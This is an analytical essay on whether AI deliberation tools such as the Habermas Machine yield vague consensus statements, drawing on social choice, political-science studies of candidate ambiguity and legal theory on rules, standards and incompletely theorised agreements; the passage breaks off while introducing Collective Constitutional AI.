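Suppose the reward model predicts that all five residents of the town will rate statement A ("safe and pleasant for everyone") at 4 out of 7. For statement B ("closed to cars at some times"), it predicts 6 from Ana, Ben and Chloe, 5 from Eli and 2 from Dev. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would select A, because A's lowest rating is 4 and B's is 2. A rule that maximises the average would select B, which averages 5 to A's 4. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which depends only on rankings and always elects a candidate that beats every other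 one head to head. B wins under this method too, because four of the five residents prefer it to A. A statement that nobody minds can therefore lose to one that most people like better. But the method doesn't reward a statement for committing to something, so A would have won if most residents had preferred it.

The machine's 2022 predecessor worked with ratings. As *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* explains, it drafted 16 candidates and picked the one with the highest group welfare W:

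W = [(1/n) × the sum of u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of members, u_i is the agreement that the reward model predicts for member i, and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. The formula gives the average predicted rating when α = 0 and approaches the lowest as α grows. In the high street example, a low α would select B and a high α would select A. Bakker and colleagues tried several versions of the rule and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest ratings that people gave. Because they compared only ratings, their result doesn't show whether protecting the least satisfied member made the statements vaguer.

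### Where commitment could enter

The reward model was trained on people's preferences, so a definite claim improves a candidate statement's chances in the simulated election only if the model predicts that the group's members will like it. No part of the election measures what a statement rules out.

The model that predicts members' preferences may also underrate definite claims. An opinion of a few sentences can't cover every detail, and if Ana's doesn't mention deliveries, the model has little basis for predicting how she would react to a draft that exempts them. A draft without exemptions doesn't require that prediction. Nobody appears to have tested for this possible bias. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system could ask a member a clarifying question when the model is very uncertain about their preferences. Ana's answer to "Would you exempt deliveries?" would improve the prediction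 and give the drafting model something specific to write.

Statements can more easily gain specific commitments during drafting, because members' opinions often contain concrete proposals that the model can use. The 2022 system's training also gave some protection against empty statements. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned the drafting model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They told raters that a good statement should "justify its stated position on the question", so a statement with no position should have scored badly. At this stage they deliberately ignored how much people agreed with the statements, to keep the model producing a variety of stances. But they warn that raters may have used the quality rating to express agreement, which would weaken the protection.

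The critiques can make the statement more or less specific, because members can ask for a definite proposal if they find the first statement empty, or ask for the removal of a proposal they dislike.

The questions probably kept the statements fairly general. Most of the seed questions for the 2022 system began with "Should we" or "Should the government". A language model used them to generate 3,500 more, and the researchers removed any generated question that was too specific or too broad for reasonable disagreement. People can answer a "Should we" question with yes or no and some reasons. If the town had asked "Should we close the high street to cars?", statement B would have been a fair answer, although it leaves the times and exemptions open.

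### What the participants preferred

Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, who were playing that role for the experiment and had no professional training. This preference doesn't tell us how specific either kind of statement was, because the mediators could have written empty statements too.

The ratings are more relevant to specificity. Tessler and colleagues report that participants found the machine's statements more informative, clear and unbiased than the mediators'. This is evidence against the idea that participants preferred the machine's statements because they were blander. The evidence is limited because raters can call a text "informative" if it explains both sides of an issue well but recommends nothing. An exclusion rate for the same statements would show whether raters were responding to how far the statements committed to a position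 or how well they explained the issue.

The groups were also less divided after the procedure. Members who only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge. A statement that took no side would give people little reason to move in the same direction, so many of the statements probably leaned towards a yes or a no. Leaning towards an answer is still a low standard for specificity, since B leans towards a yes.

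A result from 2022 is harder to interpret. Group members rated a one-sentence position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", before they wrote anything. In about half of the rounds, some agreed with it and others disagreed. In 40.8% of these divided rounds, at least one of the system's statements then got some degree of agreement from every member. These paragraph-long statements may have been real compromises, or they may have avoided the question. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not know exactly why the statements are preferred".

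The researchers found that participants preferred the system's statements to other group members' own opinions. Even between their favourite of those opinions and their favourite statement, participants preferred the statement 65% of the time. But participants hadn't written their opinions to seek consensus, so the opinions contained more claims for others to reject.

### What the minority's weight can show

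Tessler and colleagues also used text embeddings to examine whose views the statements reflected. An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers compared these lists to estimate how much the minority's opinions contributed to each statement. This is how they found that minority views had proportional weight in the first statements and more weight in the revised ones.

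The finding is about balance. In a simplified version with a single scale from −1 (against a closure) to +1 (for one), a statement's position is:

position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Suppose one member in five is at −1 and the other four are at +1. A proportional weight w of 0.2 puts the statement at 0.6, and a heavier weight of 0.3 puts it at 0.4. Both of these texts could plausibly be near 0.6:

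- "The street should be closed at weekends only, with deliveries exempt."
- "There is a good case for closing the street, but we should also take drivers' concerns seriously."

Both statements lean towards a closure and concede something to the other side. The first rules out all but one of the town's ten policies, while the second rules out none. Knowing that a statement falls between the members' positions therefore doesn't show whether it is a precise compromise or an empty one.

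The minority's heavier weight after the critiques is just as hard to interpret. The system could have added a minority proposal, which would usually make the statement exclude more, or softened a majority proposal, which would make it exclude less.

### One statement read by hand

A published example shows what the weight can miss. It comes from the 2022 system, so it has no critiques, but Bakker and colleagues chose it at random from statements that used three opinions on a question that divided the group. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads:

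- Participant 1 wanted to leave the higher limits alone, but to reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, and enforce them better.
- Participant 2 answered yes, because slower driving would save fuel and reduce pollution and deaths.
- Participant 3 thought the limits were mainly fine, and was pleased that the local area had reduced limits near places such as schools and parks.

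The system's statement opens with "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then calls for stricter enforcement, particularly near schools and in other places with many pedestrians, and for more education about the effects of driving too fast, including on fuel efficiency and pollution.

This statement does rule out some policies. Three yes-or-no choices give eight possible policies: whether to lower speed limits in built-up areas, whether to lower them on faster roads, and whether to enforce limits more strictly. If "appropriate" means that no limit should change, the statement leaves only one of the eight, which gives an exclusion rate of 0.88 and 3 bits of information. If it means that the limits are right on the whole, with room for reductions in built-up areas, two policies remain, which gives a rate of 0.75 and 2 bits. A list made with the statement in view can make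 it look more specific than it is, so the difference between the two readings is more useful than either figure.

The statement contradicts Participant 2 on both readings. It contradicts Participant 1, who wanted lower limits in built-up areas, only on the strict reading, since the looser one allows them. On the strict reading, the group has apparently agreed on a policy that only Participant 3 would accept.

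The proposals fared as follows, if Participant 2's yes covers all roads and "appropriate" has its strict meaning:

| Proposal | Supporters | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the higher limits as they are | Participants 1 and 3 | kept |
| Leave the lower limits as they are | Participant 3 | kept |
| Lower some limits in built-up areas | Participants 1 and 2 | lost |
| Lower the higher limits | Participant 2 | lost |
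| Enforce the lower limits better | Participant 1 | kept |

If each proposal is counted once per supporter, the statement keeps 4 of 7, or 0.57. This average doesn't show how uneven the result is. The statement keeps everything Participant 3 wanted, two of Participant 1's three proposals and neither of Participant 2's. Participant 2's arguments are still easy to find in the text, where fuel and pollution reappear as topics for public education, which nobody had proposed. An embedding-based measure would probably count this as influence, so a member could seem well represented even if the statement kept none of their proposals.

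The statement scores zero on disagreement. Participants 1 and 2 clearly disagree about the higher limits, and Participant 3 probably disagrees with both of them about built-up areas, but the statement mentions neither dispute. A reader of "We believe" would presumably guess that all three were content with the current limits, although two wanted at least some limits reduced.

A more specific statement might have suited the group better. "Lower the 30 mph limit near schools and parks, enforce it, and leave the higher limits alone" is close to what Participant 1 asked for, gives Participant 2 part of what they wanted, and extends something Participant 3 already likes. This is a guess, because nobody asked the three participants and the published example doesn't include their ratings. Participant 2 may well have rejected the more specific statement.

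With the Habermas Machine, Participant 2 could have objected, and the statement could then have been revised in several ways. A revision could have dropped the opening sentence, which would reduce the exclusion rate; replaced it with a lower limit near schools, which would keep the rate high; or added that one member wanted lower limits everywhere, which would report a dispute but leave the rate unchanged. Any of these changes might please Participant 2. Members tended to prefer the revised statements in the *Science* experiments, even after Tessler and colleagues accounted for the extra time and effort, but we can't infer from that preference which kind of change the machine usually made.

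In one session in the article's supplement, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but was mainly against it. It also recommended that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which no member had proposed. The revised candidates differed from the first statement only in minor details, and one member still disagreed with the majority at the end.

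Like the statement on speed limits, the one on compulsory voting takes a side on the main question and then adds a mild measure that nobody had asked for. Opposing compulsory voting rules out a policy that people seriously defend. Very few people would oppose encouraging voters to turn out, so that part hardly passes the negation check. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a researcher could count such additions across the public data.

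### Can common ground include disagreement?

In the *Science* article, Tessler and colleagues allow for a settled disagreement, in which a group's members agree about what divides them even if they don't agree on a policy. In their later essay, they describe statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. They also take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A member who endorses a statement in this sense agrees to proceed from it but doesn't necessarily adopt it as a personal view.

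The reply is sound but incomplete. The machine can write sentences like "We agree on a weekend closure but disagree about exemptions", which would be very useful to a town council, but it may not select them. Suppose one candidate statement reports that four residents want some closure and one wants none, and another candidate is B. Dev would probably prefer the first. If the other four prefer B because it sounds more decisive, B wins the election and the final statement leaves out the disagreement.

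In *Towards Automating Deliberation*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design requires every session to end in agreement. Members can't conclude that their positions are irreconcilable, and a machine that produced no agreement would count as a failure. Palomo Hernández contrasts this with the views of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher DeepMind named the system after. On this reading of Habermas, people should argue with a willingness to agree, but a discussion can succeed without reaching agreement. The *Science* article accepts that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation.

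The objection is right that the procedure always returns a winning statement, but it goes too far if it means that the statement can't acknowledge a conflict. Palomo Hernández analysed DeepMind's published descriptions of the system rather than how it works in practice, and notes that only the design team had tested it. Counting how many winning statements mention a dispute would help to settle the point. The members' opinions would also have to be checked to see whether each group had a dispute to mention.

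Another of Palomo Hernández's criticisms, that members write and vote privately and so can't question each other's arguments, bears more directly on specificity. In the town, Ben might ask Eli whether he could tolerate a weekend closure if deliveries were exempt. Eli's opinion rules out the closure, but people sometimes give up a demand in return for something they care about more. The machine can propose that trade only if it predicts that Eli might accept it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the *Science* findings "statistically sound" but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Neither criticism shows that face-to-face groups write more specific statements, which would take a direct comparison.

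### Larger groups

All these experiments used groups of five or fewer, small enough for a statement to include most of what people propose. Tessler and colleagues consider the machine's statements informative so far, but warn that optimising for endorsement among many more people might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each. It would look for common ground among the tables in each of ten clusters, then among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which is much easier than checking a single text against a thousand opinions.

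However, proposals can be lost at every stage. If each stage kept 60% of the proposals that reached it, only about 22% would survive all three (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). The intermediate statements would at least show where proposals were lost. If 40 tables asked for a deliveries exemption and no cluster's statement mentioned one, the town could put it back before the final vote.

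## Does a vaguer statement win more endorsement?

The worry that larger groups will get bland statements makes sense only if people endorse bland statements. In the town, whether they do depends on how residents treat the details a statement leaves open. Under the lenient rule, residents endorse a statement if they accept at least one policy it permits, and statements A to D win 5, 4, 3 and 2 of the five votes. Under the suspicious rule, they must accept every policy it permits, and the same statements win 0, 1, 1 and 2 votes.

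### Trust and risk

Under the lenient rule, Dev endorses statement A ("safe and pleasant for everyone") because an open street would satisfy it, and he disregards the nine closures that might satisfy it too. This is reasonable if he trusts the council to side with him, or if he will get another vote before anything happens. The suspicious rule suits people who expect their opponents to settle the details, or who could not bear one of the possible outcomes. A shopkeeper who would go out of business without deliveries has good reason to reject any statement that doesn't settle whether they are allowed.

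Most people are probably less extreme. Suppose each resident considers all the permitted policies equally likely, and endorses a statement if the chance of getting an acceptable one is high enough. The number of endorsements then depends on how high a chance they require:

| Chance required | A | B, "closed at some times" | C, "weekends only" | D, "weekends only, except …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
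| Above zero (lenient) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| At least 20% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| At least a third | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| At least half | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100% (suspicious) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If residents require a chance of at least a third, the winner is C, a draft of intermediate specificity. Endorsement can therefore rise and then fall as a statement becomes more specific. A study that looks only for a steady rise or fall could miss this pattern.

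### Vague candidates in elections

Political scientists have long asked the same question about candidates. Shepsle, in *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), modelled a vague candidate as a lottery over positions. If u(a) is the value a voter places on position a, and f(a) is the probability that the candidate will adopt it, the voter compares:

precise candidate at p: u(p)

vague candidate: the sum of f(a) × u(a) over all the possible positions

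Suppose a voter stands at 1 on a seven-point scale. The precise candidate stands at 4, and the vague one is equally likely to adopt 3, 4 or 5. If the voter's loss is the square of the distance, it is 9 for the precise candidate and averages 9.67 for the vague one, so the voter prefers the precise candidate. If the loss equals the distance, it averages 3 for both. If it is the square root of the distance, the voter slightly prefers the vague candidate, whose average loss is 1.72 against 1.73 for the precise one. In this model, a vague candidate with the same average position appeals more only to voters who like risk. Callander and Wilson point out that voters are on average somewhat risk-averse.

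*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) tested whether vaguer positions win more support, using a sample of 1,001 US adults. Participants chose between two candidates, one precise and one vague about how much the government should spend on services. The vague candidate's position covered three of the seven points on the scale, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much. Half of the participants saw the candidates' party labels, and half saw only letters such as A and B.

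| Situation | Chose the vague candidate, letters only | Chose the vague candidate, party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all situations | 50% | 50% |
| Precise candidate in the middle of the vague range | 32% | 50% |
| Voter halfway between the two candidates | 64% | 62% |

Candidates' positions affected their support far more than their precision did. When candidates were identified only by letters, support for the vague candidate ranged from 4%, when the precise candidate was much closer to the voter's position, to 94%, when the vague candidate was much closer. Tomz and Van Houweling then repeated many of the choices with the same people, replacing the vague candidate with a precise one at the middle of the vague range. Being vague rather than precise raised a candidate's support by 0.8 percentage points with letters and 2.1 points with party labels, though the 0.8-point gain could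 easily be due to chance.

The middle row of the table comes closest to redrafting a consensus statement, because the two candidates differ only in precision. Only a third of participants chose the vague one when there were no party labels. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that the side-by-side comparison made vagueness look like a fault. *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty* (Tiemann, 2025) repeated the comparison with 1,593 German voters on a left–right scale, and 51.4% chose the vague party, so the penalty for vagueness may not be general.

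Party labels provide some evidence about trust. Voters placed vague candidates from their own party 0.32 scale steps closer to themselves than the middle of the candidate's range, but did not reliably place vague opponents further away. Vague candidates did 5.3 points better than precise ones among voters from their own party, but vagueness made no net difference among voters from the opposing party. People may similarly give a vague statement the benefit of the doubt if they feel the group is on their side, though the five residents, who disagree about almost everything, might not.

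Voters also react differently when they don't know the range of possibilities. Tiemann described some parties as having avoided clear positions or as internally divided, without giving a range, and these descriptions reduced support for them. The descriptions also gave voters reasons to think badly of the party, so we can't attribute all of the lost support to uncertainty. In the town example, Statement C leaves open three known exemptions, whereas A gives residents little idea of what the council might do. If residents react as Tiemann's voters did, C should lose little support for being less specific than D, but A could lose a lot.

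There is little direct evidence on statements as empty as A. The vague candidates in the US experiment still ruled out four of the seven positions. Tomz and Van Houweling examined 429 statements about taxes from US election debates in 2007 and 2008, and found that fewer than 1% were compatible with every position on the scale.

Other studies find that the effect of vagueness varies. Tiemann describes research by Nasr on 22,000 people in fourteen European countries, in which the effect depended on the kind of unclarity and on the political context. Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, found that ambiguity about health care gave Kamala Harris little or no advantage over two rivals for the 2020 Democratic nomination and hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some participants. Cahill advises candidates for the US House to be clear. Krupnikov and Ryan (2017), in *Choice vs. Action*,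 distinguish between choosing an ambiguous candidate and acting on that choice. The same distinction matters for endorsement ratings, because people can tick "agree" without having to act on it.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

A group that wants a more specific statement needs to know how much endorsement it would have to give up. A trade-off curve plots the highest endorsement that any statement can attain at each level of specificity. For the town, we can calculate the whole curve by treating every combination of the ten policies as a possible statement:

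| Policies excluded, out of 10 | Best endorsement, lenient rule | Best endorsement, suspicious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |

Even under the lenient rule, A is less specific than it needs to be. A statement could offer four options: an open street, Eli's weekday closure, a weekend closure with nobody exempt, and a weekend closure with residents and disabled drivers exempt. All five residents would endorse it, and it excludes six policies. C could also win more endorsements without becoming less specific. Removing the open street from the list of four options gives a statement that excludes seven policies, as C does, but wins four endorsements instead of three. Comparing only the four drafts would therefore exaggerate how many endorsements a statement loses by being more specific.

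With real participants, a researcher has to estimate the curve from a sample of statements:

1. Collect the members' opinions and a list of rival positions before drafting anything.
2. Choose several exclusion rates, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and have a model write 20 candidates on the same question at each level.
3. Have readers who don't know the intended levels check which positions each candidate rules out, and discard the candidates that miss their target.
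4. Have members rate the remaining candidates, and select the one with the highest endorsement at each level.
5. Measure the endorsement of the selected statements again with members who have not seen them, because the best of 20 ratings is partly luck.

All the candidate statements should have the same length. A vague recommendation needs fewer words than a detailed one, and if the model fills the remaining space with good reasons, people may endorse the reasons rather than the recommendation. One solution is to give every candidate the same paragraph of reasons and vary only the recommendation, keeping it to a fixed length of, say, 25 words. Any words added to bring a vague recommendation up to that length should be as dull as possible.

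Few members would rate 80 statements. A model could predict the ratings and choose a shortlist for members to rate, but if its predictions are too low for specific statements, the curve will overstate how much endorsement falls as specificity rises. Members should also rate a few randomly chosen candidates at each level of specificity, to check the predictions.

### How many people must one statement satisfy?

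Generative social choice, the framework that Fish and colleagues developed, makes the designer choose a point on such a curve. Its generative query looks for the statement that maximises the r-th highest utility in a group. Suppose a resident's utility is the chance of getting an acceptable policy, again with all permitted policies equally likely. If the query can choose only among the four drafts, the result depends on r as follows:

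| r | A | B | C | D | Selected draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | D |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 | C |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |

Each additional resident the statement has to satisfy makes the selected draft less specific. With r = 1, the query satisfies only Ana, for whom B, C and D are equally good. But at r = 5, a query that can generate its own text would do better than A, because it could return the four-option statement, which gives everyone a chance of at least 0.25. Even a statement that has to satisfy everyone can rule out most of the policies if the drafter looks for a short list of options instead of a phrase that covers everything.

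The definition of utility affects the result as much as r does. Fish and colleagues chose the whole-view definition to avoid vague, inoffensive slates. Under that definition, someone who wants a weekend closure with deliveries exempt would give A a low rating, even if they agreed with every word.

Fish and colleagues also avoid relying on one statement to suit everybody. Their process produces a slate of several statements and assigns each person to one, with the same number of people per statement. It aims to satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If any 20 people would all rate some possible statement at 6 or higher, the process must assign at least one of them a statement that that person rates at 6 or higher. A large enough group with a definite shared view therefore can't be left with only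 platitudes.

In the town, one statement that names a single policy can satisfy two residents, two such statements can satisfy three, and four can satisfy all five. These statements leave nothing open, so the lenient and suspicious rules give the same result. The slate eases the trade-off because it doesn't have to express a common position. Its four statements recommend four incompatible policies, so the council learns what people want but not what they have agreed to do.

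Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in the sequel *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, replace the fixed number of statements with a word budget. A statement needs enough supporters to pay for its length:

supporters needed = (words in the statement × number of people) / total word budget, rounded up

With 50 people and a budget of 100 words, a statement of 20 words needs 10 supporters and one of 40 words needs 20. This discourages padding, but it also means that a short platitude needs fewer supporters than a detailed proposal. The algorithm partly counteracts this by looking first for statements that people approve of at the highest level and accepting weaker approval only when no such statement has enough supporters. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also found that GPT-4o often used fewer words than it was allowed, which could leave out some detail. Length is only a rough guide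 to specificity, though, since "Close the street to all cars all week" excludes nine policies in eight words.

### Ambiguity and support on Pol.is

Dong and colleagues tested whether more ambiguous proposals had wider support in four public Pol.is conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan in 2015 and three that were part of Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy. They scored the ambiguity of participants' proposals with simulated DELTA, which measures how much simulated readers disagree about how a text applies to cases.

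Pol.is had sorted the participants in each conversation into two groups with different voting patterns. Dong and colleagues used the lower of the two groups' agreement rates as the bridging score. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a proposal, its score is 0.3, so a proposal has to appeal to both groups to score well. They included only proposals that at least 20% of each group had voted on, and then repeated the analysis with other cutoffs.

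| Conversation | Proposals at the 20% cutoff | Rank correlation between ambiguity and bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing in Taiwan | 63 | no clear relation at any cutoff |
| Production and consumption in Austria | 126 | no clear relation at any cutoff |
| Housing in Austria | 91 | weakly negative with no cutoff, no stable relation otherwise |
| Energy in Austria | 133 | negative at every cutoff |

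None of the four conversations shows the stable positive correlation we would expect if ambiguity won support from both sides. In the energy conversation, more ambiguous proposals had less support across the groups. The rank correlation was statistically significant for cutoffs from 10% to 40%, ranging from −0.14 to −0.30. The linear correlation at the 20% cutoff was weaker and not significant, and Dong and colleagues call the finding suggestive. They think a proposal may need to answer the question thoughtfully to win over both sides, and that an ambiguous one may reassure neither.

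The test could have missed a modest effect in any single conversation. With 63 to 133 proposals per conversation, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.17 to 0.25 to stand out from chance. The simulated scores are also imprecise. For the university speech policies, they correlated at 0.48 with human scores. If they are equally accurate here, which nobody has checked, and their errors are unrelated to support, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only about 0.19. But a correlation of 0.19 in all four conversations would have been hard to miss when the results are combined.

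A bigger problem is that DELTA can rate an empty text as unambiguous. If platitudes such as "Energy policy should be fair" got low ambiguity scores and were popular, they could produce a negative correlation between ambiguity and support. The results therefore count against the idea that disagreement over a text's meaning wins support, but they don't show whether empty texts win support. Calculating an exclusion rate for the same proposals would address that question.

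Other features of the proposals could have hidden or created a relationship between ambiguity and the bridging score. Dong and colleagues did not control for length or extreme rhetoric, and they scored GPT-5's English translations of Chinese and German proposals. Pol.is also lets people pass on a proposal, and the agreement rates exclude passes. If ambiguous wording mostly makes people pass, the bridging score won't reflect that effect.

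### Ambiguity and support in the Habermas Machine's statements

Dong and colleagues also examined the winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly. They used only the 203 discussions that began with at least one member in favour of the proposal and at least one against, which left 1,706 ratings. They ranked the statements on each question by ambiguity and looked at how agreement changed from the least to the most ambiguous.

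The share of members who strongly agreed fell significantly as ambiguity rose. The shares who slightly agreed or were neutral together grew by a similar amount, while disagreement changed modestly. Ambiguous wording seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. This doesn't fit the lenient rule, under which looser wording should win agreement from people who would otherwise object.

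The effect of this on a drafting system depends on how the system counts endorsement. If it averages ratings, losing strong agreement would lower a statement's score. If it counts everyone who at least slightly agrees, only the shift to neutral would change the score. If it uses the rating of the least satisfied member, the score would change little. So even if people do prefer clear statements, some selection rules would do little to favour them.

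The finding is still only a correlation. Deep division within a group might cause both the ambiguity and the weak agreement, because the machine can't produce a statement with a clear position for the group and its members can't agree strongly with anything. The analysis also covers only statements that won their group's ranking, which could bias the result in either direction. Vagueness would look more popular than it is if vague candidates won only when they had some other attraction, and less popular if clear candidates needed one.

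The public data allow a better comparison, because members rated every candidate they saw, usually four at a time. A researcher could score how much each candidate in a round ruled out, then check whether members agreed more with those that ruled out less. The people, the question and the opinions would be the same for every candidate, so differences between groups could not explain the result. This would still not show how selection for endorsement affects specificity, since nobody has compared the machine's statements before and after such selection.

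### An experiment that would decide the matter

A randomised experiment would have to answer two questions: whether less specific wording raises endorsement, and whether selecting for endorsement makes statements less specific.

For the first, a researcher could write several versions of one recommendation, each permitting everything the next one permits and more, as Statements A to D do. All versions should have the same length and contain the same reasons. Each member would rate one randomly chosen version, because seeing two together could make the vaguer one look evasive. Detecting a fall in endorsement from 70% to 60% would take about 350 people per version. Detecting a three-point effect, which is closer to those in the candidate experiments, would take nearly 4,000 per version.

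The experiment should also vary trust, for example by telling half of the participants that their own group will settle the remaining details and the other half that an outside body will. If vague wording raises endorsement only in the first half, people endorse it because they expect a say later. A drafting system trained on their ratings would then misrepresent how they would vote on a text that somebody else will apply.

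To answer the second question, a researcher could have a model write 32 candidate statements for each of several hundred groups. Members would rate a random selection, and the researcher would compare the winner's exclusion rate with the average for the rated candidates. The difference would measure the effect of selection alone. Repeating the comparison with a model trained on members' ratings would show whether training adds to that effect. If the winners rule out as much as the average candidate and training doesn't lower the average, empty statements must have some other cause, such as the questions people discuss or the instructions the model receives.

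## When is an abstract statement a legitimate agreement?

Some groups will want an abstract statement even if nothing in the drafting system favours one. The five residents may have no time to settle the exemptions, or may expect the high street to change in ways they can't predict. Statement A ("safe and pleasant for everyone") could then be an honest first step, but it could also be a way to avoid the argument about cars. Its exclusion rate is zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires an account of what makes an abstraction legitimate, a question lawyers have worked on for much longer than AI researchers.

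### Agreeing without a shared theory

*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) calls an agreement incompletely theorised when the people who accept it don't share a general theory, or don't share the steps from that theory to a concrete conclusion. People may agree on a principle but not on what follows from it, as when they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. They may also agree on a result for different reasons, as when one person wants to protect an endangered species out of a duty to nature and another because it might provide a medicine.

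Sunstein can be cited in defence of statement A, but most of his argument is about agreement on results. One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted punishments to match how much each criminal deserved, but the members ranked the crimes differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in sentences to crime rates. The commission adopted neither theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

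Statement D ("closed to cars at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers") could be an agreement of this kind. Suppose Ana supports it because she wants cleaner air, and Ben because he wants children to be safe. Neither has to persuade the other, and D still excludes nine of the town's ten policies. Agora's quality score would count the missing reasons as a fault, although leaving them out may have made the agreement possible.

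Sunstein lists seven advantages of such agreements, and only some carry over to abstract principles. One is that opponents can show each other respect by not attacking each other's deepest convictions. A has this advantage because Dev can sign it without giving up anything he believes about drivers. Another is that the law can change as people's moral views change, and an abstract text leaves room for that. Sunstein also argues that busy judges save time by deciding a case without settling the theory behind it, but a group that adopts A saves time only by leaving the case undecided.

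Sunstein does defend abstract agreements in one setting, the making of constitutions. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he describes agreement on formulations such as "freedom of speech" as crucial to it. The drawback, which he identifies in the earlier lectures, is that when people agree only on a principle, much of the work of giving it content falls to others who never agreed to it. US legislators, for example, have told agencies to make regulations "feasible" or "reasonable" and left them to work out what that means. A country with a new constitution has courts and a legislature to continue the work, but five people who met once to discuss a high street may have nobody to do so.

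### Deciding now or deciding later

Economists of law treat the same choice as a question of timing. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. For example, "No cars on Saturdays" is a rule, while "No unreasonable driving on Saturdays" is a standard, because drivers learn what was unreasonable only when a warden or court decides.

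Kaplow separates this question from how detailed a law is. "No vehicles at any time" is a very simple rule. "The warden shall weigh the driver's need, the number of pedestrians, the weather and the time of day" is a detailed standard, but a driver who has read it still can't tell whether they may drive in. The standard could easily get the higher specificity rating. The common complaint that rules catch people they shouldn't and miss people they should is often about simple laws rather than rules in general, and a more detailed rule might answer it.

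Whether a group should settle a question in advance depends largely on how often it will come up, so an abstract statement is easier to defend when it leaves out rare cases than when it leaves out frequent ones. Suppose the residents would need 20 hours of meetings to settle the exemption for deliveries, and leaving it open would mean a 15-minute argument at the barrier for each van. With ten vans every weekend, the arguments would take up 20 hours within eight weekends, so the residents should settle the matter now. They can reasonably leave open whether a film crew may park on the street, which might come up once in five years, and let whoever is in charge at the time decide.

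Some cases are impossible to settle in advance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on two handicaps lawmakers face: "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The residents may not foresee delivery robots, and even if they did, they might not know what they wanted to do about them. D doesn't cover robots, since a robot isn't a car. A sentence about purpose, such as "The aim is to let people walk in the road without watching for traffic", would help a later reader decide such cases. It is more abstract than D, but adding it to D would leave everything the residents have agreed in place.

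### When vague wording is unfair

US courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* explains that a law must define what it prohibits clearly enough for ordinary people to understand, and in a way that doesn't encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court considers the second requirement, guidance for enforcement, more important.

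In *Papachristou v. Jacksonville* (1972), published online by Justia, the Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance on both grounds. The ordinance had a long list of the kinds of people whom the police could arrest, including "habitual loafers", but adding more such phrases only gave the police more reasons to choose from. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford*, decided the same year and quoted in Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, the Court warned that a vague law leaves "basic policy matters" to police officers, judges and juries, who then decide them case by case and subjectively.

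A consensus statement imposes no criminal penalty, so the doctrine doesn't apply to it directly, but the objection about delegation does. If the council turns A into a bylaw and tells a warden to keep the street "pleasant", the warden will be making the town's traffic policy, and may favour traders they know.

The courts also apply the doctrine more strictly when more is at stake. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, they are particularly strict with laws that affect free expression. A town could likewise tolerate more abstraction in a statement about the style of its street lamps than in one that could leave a shopkeeper without deliveries.

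Another objection is that an abstract agreement merely postpones the dispute. Postponing it can be worthwhile if that brings together people who would otherwise have walked away. The evidence on Pol.is and the Habermas Machine gives little support to the idea that ambiguous wording does this among the public, though Dong and colleagues allow that it may still help political elites bargain. That would make sense, because negotiators usually know which questions they have left open and expect to meet again, which may not be true of members of the public who endorse a statement online.

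### Principles for a chatbot, chosen by vote

All of these arguments apply to principles that the public writes for AI systems. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an early attempt to train a language model on such principles. The researchers used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written constitution. The model compares pairs of possible responses and learns to prefer the ones that fit the principles better.

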